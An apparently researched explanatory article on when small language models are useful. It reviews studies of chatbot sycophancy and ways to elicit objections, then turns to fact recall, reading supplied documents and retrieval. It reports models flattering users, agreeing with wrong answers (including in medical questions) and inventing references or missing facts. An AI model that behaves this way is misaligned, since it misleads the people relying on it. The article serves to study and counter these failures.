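Suppose a hidden rule allows any three even numbers from 2 to 100, and a user who has seen 2-4-6 guesses "even numbers rising by two". The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both rules. Only 48 sequences fit the user's rule, while 125,000 fit the true one, so a random draw would produce 8-10-12 about 2,600 times as often under the user's rule. Someone who believes the example is random should therefore become much more confident in the wrong rule, even though an example drawn at random from the true rule would almost certainly have disproved it.

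Batista and Griffiths express the general result as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\bigr] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here $h$ is a possible explanation, $d_0$ is what people knew at the start, and $d_1$ is an example the chatbot chose to fit each person's guess. The average is over people who guess each explanation in proportion to how plausible it was at the start. As a group, they end up no closer to the truth, but each person who keeps receiving examples that fit their guess becomes more certain of it.

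To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot was GPT-5.1-Chat, with different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
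|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The standard chatbot's results were similar to those of the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. Praise therefore seems to have mattered less than the examples people saw.

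The difference between random examples and the standard chatbot is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating. The task was a number puzzle that takes about five minutes, so the results may not apply to political beliefs or career plans.

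None of these experiments measured how a small model affects its users. A small model's clumsier replies might be less persuasive, or people might accept them just as readily.

### Asking a question instead of stating a view

Users are often advised to ask "Is this a good plan?" instead of saying "This is a good plan." Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this advice in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements that varied in certainty, grammatical person and whether the answer was yes or no. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two of those models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and three related habits.

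Sycophancy scores were close to zero when the user asked a question and about 24 percentage points higher when the user made a statement. Scores also rose as the user sounded more certain.

The researchers then compared ways of reducing sycophancy in answers to statements. The last column is calculated from their published estimates.

| Method | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
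|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Having the model turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Having a separate model rewrite it, so that the answering model sees only the question | 81% |

Someone who rewrites their statement as a question before sending it does much the same thing as the method in the last row, because the model never sees their opinion. The score may exaggerate the benefit, though, because a question contains no opinion for the answer to agree with. A lower agreement score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

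All three models in that study are too large to run on a laptop, so the benefit for small models may be larger or smaller. The reduction was larger when the answering model never saw the original statement, which suggests that users should remove their opinion as well as rephrase the statement as a question. If an earlier message already revealed the opinion, it's better to start a new chat.

Leaving an opinion out of the prompt works better than stating it hesitantly. On factual questions, small models agree with a hesitant user less often than with a confident one, but several models in Huang and colleagues' study readily agreed with opinions that began "I may be wrong, but".

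### Presenting the idea as someone else's

Attributing an idea to somebody else can make a model slightly less likely to agree with it. Wang and colleagues found that models of about 7 billion parameters agreed less when the prompt said "they believe" instead of "I believe". Dubois and colleagues tested larger models and found that changing "I" to "the user" reduced sycophancy slightly, but less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

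A model's accuracy can depend on whom the user credits with a suggested answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, eight of which have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They added a right or wrong answer to each question in 21 ways. Attributing a wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, the second-largest drop. The largest, 29 points, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may work partly by asking the model to continue with a view it is said to hold already.

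A wrong answer attributed to ChatGPT misled the model less than one attributed to an expert. Someone who wants to disguise their own idea should therefore not attribute it to an authority. They should also avoid "we", which people often use when they treat a chatbot as a partner. The questions in this study had single correct answers, so the ranking of sources might differ for a business plan.

### Asking for objections

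Small models tend to agree less when asked for an independent judgment. In a check on part of their data, Huang and colleagues found that the request "Please make your own independent judgment rather than following my perspective" lowered agreement with unsupported statements by about 20 percentage points and support for Reddit posters in the wrong by about 4. Asking for reassurance raised them by about 22 and 15 points, respectively. Two paraphrases of each request had similar effects.

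The prompt's wording made less difference when models gave open-ended advice, the test closest to a real conversation. Several models supported the user at a high rate under most versions of the prompt. Asking a model to be independent may therefore do little when people seek advice, which is when they most want an independent view.

Asking for the strongest objections goes further, but the answer doesn't show whether an idea is good, because a model told to object will also object to good ideas. Suppose it reports a serious problem with 95% of good ideas and 97% of bad ones. If an idea had a 50% chance of being good, an objection lowers that chance only to 49.5%, so it is as uninformative as the automatic agreement in the earlier example.

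A small model's objection can be useful if it draws attention to something the user can check, even if the model would have criticised any plan. For example, if it points out that a café's busiest months coincide with its owner's other job, the owner can check a calendar. Any statistics or named studies that an objection depends on need checking, because small models often invent them.

The number-puzzle experiment suggests that it helps to ask a model for considerations before stating a preference. Contradicting people's guesses made them less sure, but they found the rule most often when the examples were unrelated to their guess. A user could ask "What should someone consider before opening a café?" before mentioning their own plan. The model can't select points to suit a view the user hasn't stated, although its list will still reflect the gaps and common opinions in its training text.

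### Asking for both sides in separate chats

Someone who already has a view on a plan can test whether the model is just agreeing with them. In one chat they say they favour the plan, and in another they say they oppose it, keeping everything else the same. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence about whether the plan is good. This test is a rough way to estimate the numbers in the Bayes example for a particular case.

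The test is likely to reveal when a small model is just agreeing with the user, because all 14 models in Seo and colleagues' study were most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. Each side needs its own chat because otherwise the model's argument for the first side is still in its context when it considers the second.

If the model gives the same verdict in both chats, it probably isn't just agreeing with the user, but it may be repeating a common opinion or an error from its training. Mixed verdicts, such as enthusiasm in one chat and vague doubts in the other, are hard to interpret, and the model's arguments are then more useful. None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions after comparing two chats.

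### Uses that suit a small model

A small model is useful for rehearsing an explanation. A student can explain photosynthesis to the model, have it ask questions a beginner might ask, and check any uncertain point in a textbook. The student supplies most of the content, and a foolish question from the model wastes only a few seconds. The model shouldn't grade the explanation, because it may praise a mistake.

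A small model is also useful for listing considerations when the user can judge each item. Someone moving to another city, for example, might ask for ten practical things people forget. The list is worthwhile even if nine are obvious and only one, such as checking the notice period on a lease, is new to them. It may leave out something important, so it shouldn't be the only preparation.

Small models are particularly useful for private drafts because they can run without sending text to a company's servers. Someone could work out how to tell their manager that they are ill, or write an angry resignation letter they never intend to send. For the draft to stay private, the app has to run the model and keep its chats on the device, and some apps offer both local and online models. The user can ask for a shorter or calmer version without asking whether the decision itself is right.

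### Uses that don't

A small model is a bad tool for settling a quarrel, because it gets only one side of the story, usually from someone who wants support. The problem isn't limited to small models. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. A model can help draft an apology, but someone who knows both people is better placed to judge whether one is due.

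Small models are also unsuitable as sounding boards for medical judgement, even for users who know the subject. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studied sycophancy on 500 medical questions. In longer conversations, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The rate of sycophantic answers was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other categories, so a model that keeps its answer under pressure on one medical topic may change it on another.

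Financial decisions carry similar risks. Someone asking whether to put their savings into a friend's business often hopes for a yes, and a small model may invent figures that support one. The model can help them prepare questions for an adviser, but they shouldn't rely on it to judge whether the investment is sound.

The hardest misuse to notice is asking the model to check a belief the user already holds. For example, a person who suspects that a colleague is undermining them can describe three incidents and ask whether there is a pattern. The model will probably find one, because the person chose incidents that fit the suspicion. A better use is to ask what evidence would distinguish hostility from ordinary carelessness, and then look for that evidence outside the chat.

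## When is a small model useful for recalling facts?

A small model is useful for recalling a fact when checking its answer takes much less time than finding the fact another way. The model can then save time even if most of its answers are wrong. Someone who doesn't check the answers will accept the wrong ones too.

### How often the model has to be right

Say that finding a fact from scratch takes $T$ minutes, checking a suggested answer takes $c$ minutes, and the model is right with probability $p$. Asking the model takes only a few seconds, so the calculation ignores it. Someone who asks first always spends $c$ minutes on the check and, if the answer is wrong, still has to search. On average this takes

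$$c + (1-p)T$$

minutes, which is less than $T$ when

$$p > \frac{c}{T}.$$

If checking an answer takes one minute and searching for it takes ten, asking the model first saves time only if the model is right more than 10% of the time. At 30%, asking first takes eight minutes on average. At 5%, it takes ten and a half, so going straight to the search is faster. This assumes that the user checks the answer. Without the check, a model that is right 30% of the time leaves the user with a wrong answer 70% of the time.

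A small model saves no time if checking its answer takes as long as looking it up. To confirm that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, the user has to open the same encyclopedia page that would have given the date.

A small model helps most when the user can describe something but has forgotten its name, because dictionaries and encyclopedias are arranged by name. Someone who has forgotten the word "palimpsest" can't look it up, but can ask the model what to call a manuscript page that a scribe scraped clean and wrote on again. The user can then check the suggested word in a dictionary in seconds. Asking for ten candidates at once improves the odds that the right word is among them and adds only a few seconds of reading.

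### Which facts are worth asking about

The verdicts in this table are estimates based on the rule above and on how well small models recall different facts. They don't come from timing real users.

| Kind of fact | How to check it | Worth asking a small model first? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten word | Recognise it, then confirm it in a dictionary | Yes |
| Forgotten film or book title | Read a plot summary | Usually, if the work is well known |
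| Well-known fact | Look it up | Rarely, because a search is just as quick |
| Name of an obscure person or place | Search for the name and compare the details | Seldom, because the model is usually wrong |
| Date or number | Find a source that states it | No, because the check is the search |
| Scholarly reference | Search for the title, then compare every detail | Only for famous papers |
| Software package | Find it in the official registry and see who publishes it | Only if the user checks every name |

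Small models recall common facts best, and those are also the quickest to find without a model. Llama 3.1 8B got 30% of its scholarly references fully right, which is enough to save time if checking a reference takes one minute and searching for one takes ten. But most of the papers it got right were famous. If a search would find such a paper in two minutes, more than half of the model's references would have to be right for it to save time.

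For software packages, it isn't enough to confirm that the name exists, because an attacker may have registered it. The user also needs to check who publishes the package and whether other people have used it for some time.

A model can also get a fact right by guessing. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked ten models about 14,000 facts of 16 kinds. The models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, apparently because a name often suggests a nationality. For questions about colours, they tended to give a common answer such as red. Correctly naming a little-known poet's nationality is therefore weak evidence that a model knows when the poet was born.

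### When a wrong answer looks familiar

The quickest check is for the user to recognise the answer, but this works only if wrong answers look wrong. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that the user mistakenly accepts, and assume that the user accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If a model is right 30% of the time, and a user accepts every correct answer and one in twenty of the wrong ones, about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the user accepts half of the wrong ones, the figure rises to 54%.

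A forgotten word is easy to recognise because the user already knows what it means. An invented reference is harder to reject because its parts, such as common surnames and real journal names, look familiar. A wrong year on a real paper is even harder to notice, since the user may remember the title and assume the rest is right too.

In a 2025 Apple video for developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, the company's on-device model listed ten popular bagel flavours but described a plain bagel as having lots of toppings. Anyone who has eaten a plain bagel would notice the mistake, but most people would miss a similar one about a regional bread they had never seen.

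Checking the answer against something the user remembers independently is safer. For example, someone trying to recall a film might remember a scene on a ferry and look for it in a plot summary. They should leave the ferry out of the question, because the model could otherwise work it into its answer.

### Giving the model a document to read

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if the user supplies a document that contains it. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested how well 33 models read documents they couldn't have memorised. A program invented people, companies and contracts, stored them in a database, and wrote leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the database held the correct answer to every question. The smallest collection had 110 documents (about 32,000 tokens), and the next had 369 (about 128,000 tokens).

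Some questions had no answer in the documents because they named a person who didn't appear there or asked for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The last two columns below show how often each model invented an answer to these questions.

| Model | Right on facts in one document, 32K | Same, 128K | Invented a missing fact, 32K | Same, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
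| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 33.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 86.6% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 51.1% | 62.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.5% | not tested | 30.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.2% | not tested | 46.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1% | 69.9% | 21.6% | 35.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Qwen3 4B Instruct found facts in documents more reliably than Llama 3.1 405B, an older model about a hundred times its size. Reading a fact from a document therefore seems to depend much less on size than recalling it does. But Qwen3 4B Instruct also invented an answer to about a third of the questions that had no answer in the document, so a model that finds facts reliably may still fail to indicate when one is missing.

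Roig writes that most models invented answers more often as the documents got longer. In the published results, the rate rose for 13 of 24 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and for nine of 11 between 128,000 and 200,000. Of the six small models tested at the first two lengths, three got worse and three got better. The shortest test had only about 11 questions without an answer, each asked eight times, so its rates are imprecise.

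Small models had much more trouble combining facts from several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. Qwen3 4B Instruct got 69.3% of these questions right at 32,000 tokens and 17.8% at 200,000. In 37% of its attempts at the longer length, it kept writing until it reached the output limit.

A user should therefore give a small model the relevant page rather than a whole folder, and ask whether a lease mentions pets before asking about the pet deposit. It also helps to have the model quote the sentence that supports its answer. The user can search the document for that sentence in a few seconds, and if it isn't there, the model has invented it.

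### Letting the model search

When the user has no document to supply, software can search a collection of texts and add the best matches to the prompt. Developers call this retrieval. Mallen and colleagues found that it helps most with obscure subjects. They measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. When given the best-matching paragraph from Wikipedia, even a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo did better on these questions than GPT-3 did without one.

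Later results for small chat models are less encouraging. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) compared the accuracy of such models with and without retrieval on sets of 200 questions.

| Model | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0% | 17.5% |

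The Llama model answered a different set of questions and wasn't compressed, so scores are comparable only within a row. All four models did worse with retrieval, but the search was poor, so they were mostly reading irrelevant text. The search covered only about 2% of Wikipedia, and its top five results included the answer for roughly a quarter of the questions in the main test. (The paper's figure of 16% seems to include a third set of questions that the searched text didn't cover at all.)

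Pandey also gave the Qwen models a passage that always contained the words of the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model then answered 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without the passage, but only 58.4% of those it had got right. Because it had got only 18.5% of the questions right without the passage, the gains outweighed the losses, and its overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points. The same calculation gives gains of four to five points for the two smaller Qwen models.

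Pandey concludes that models of this size can't make good use of retrieved text, but the test probably understates their ability. A passage counted as suitable if it contained the answer's words, so for a question about the Eiffel Tower, a passage that mentioned 1889 in another context would have qualified. The scoring also required an exact match. When the 3-billion-parameter model replied that workers built the tower between 1887 and 1889, it got no credit because the expected answer was just "1889". Accepting wordy and partial answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

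Even so, irrelevant text lowered these models' scores, and telling them to ignore it barely helped. Qwen2.5 3B scored 19.5% without any text, 12.0% when told to answer from the retrieved text, and 12.5% when told to use that text only if it was useful.

One remedy is to search only when the model is unlikely to know the answer. Mallen and colleagues did this by skipping the search for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had many views. Accuracy improved by up to 10%, and the cost of running GPT-3 fell by half. The method doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and a user can apply a rough version by looking up anything few people write about.

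Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the documentation for its Gemma 4 models, includes a more recent comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Search raised the 26-billion-parameter model's score from 8.7% to 17.2% and the 31-billion-parameter model's from 19.5% to 26.5%. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 5.2% without search, but Google doesn't report its score with search, so this comparison doesn't show whether a small model would benefit as much.

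Search can also introduce errors. For 10% of Mallen and colleagues' questions, GPT-3 answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when given a retrieved paragraph. Its overall accuracy still rose by seven points, so the paragraphs must have corrected its answers to about 17% of the questions. Small models often give up a correct answer when a user endorses a wrong one, and a web page with the wrong answer may well have the same effect. Someone who uses search should open the source and check that it is reliable, because a model can quote a bad page accurately.

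### What the makers advise

Apple and Google both warn developers not to use their small models as reference works. In a 2025 conference video, Apple says its on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, has limited knowledge of the world. Apple tells developers not to rely on the model for facts, to put verified information in the prompt if they need facts, and to check the output thoroughly. It suggests using the model to write dialogue for a bakery game, where an odd bagel flavour might be funny. In another session from the same conference, Apple recommends the model for summarising, extracting and classifying text.

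Google DeepMind's documentation for all sizes of Gemma 4 says that the models "are not knowledge bases" and can produce incorrect or outdated statements. Their training data ends in January 2025, so they need search to answer questions about later events.

The amount of verified text a developer can supply is also limited. Apple's *Prompting an on-device foundation model* recommends keeping a prompt to between one and three paragraphs. A discussion on Apple's developer site, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, gives the model's limit as about 4,000 tokens, an eighth of Roig's smallest collection. The length a model accepts is a poor guide to how much text it can use. The two smallest Gemma 4 models accept 128,000 tokens, but they scored only 19.1% and 25.4% on a test of finding information in a text of that length. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% and the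 31-billion-parameter version 66.4%.

Apple also notes that if a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, the task may be too hard for it however the developer words the prompt. Rewording a factual question until the answer looks right is therefore a bad idea, because the user may stop at the made-up answer that sounds most plausible.

### Choosing a safeguard

Each of these safeguards catches different errors.

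| Safeguard | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again in several new chats | Under a minute, with no internet connection | Inventions that change each time | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Looking up every name and number | Often a minute or more for each | Most invented names and wrong details | Mistakes in the source |
| Sending the question to a larger model | A connection, sometimes a fee, and some loss of privacy | Many facts the small model never stored | Facts that are rare even for a large model |

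Asking a small model the same question again is most informative when the answers differ. If three chats give three different dates for the same event, at least two must be wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence of accuracy, and they are no evidence if the app always picks the most probable token, since the same prompt will then produce the same answer every time. Each attempt needs a new chat so the model can't copy its earlier answer.

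A larger model can recall much more, as Smith and colleagues found with scholarly references. But the largest model they tested, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. By their formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on school dropout. For facts that obscure, looking them up is better than asking a larger model.

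Smith and colleagues gave every model the same requests. They didn't test a system that sends only some questions to a larger model. Such a system has to decide which questions to send, and stated confidence is a poor basis for that decision, since few small models passed Shen's test for safe deferral. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the documentation for its developer tools, describes how an app can send requests to a larger model on Apple's servers or let the on-device model search a database. It doesn't report how much either option improves factual accuracy.

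Looking things up is the most reliable of the three, but it can lead a user to reject a real source. SourceVerify failed to confirm 17 real papers for Smith and colleagues, and each of those references had at least one mistake, such as the wrong year, journal or co-author. Before discarding a reference, the user should search for the title alone.
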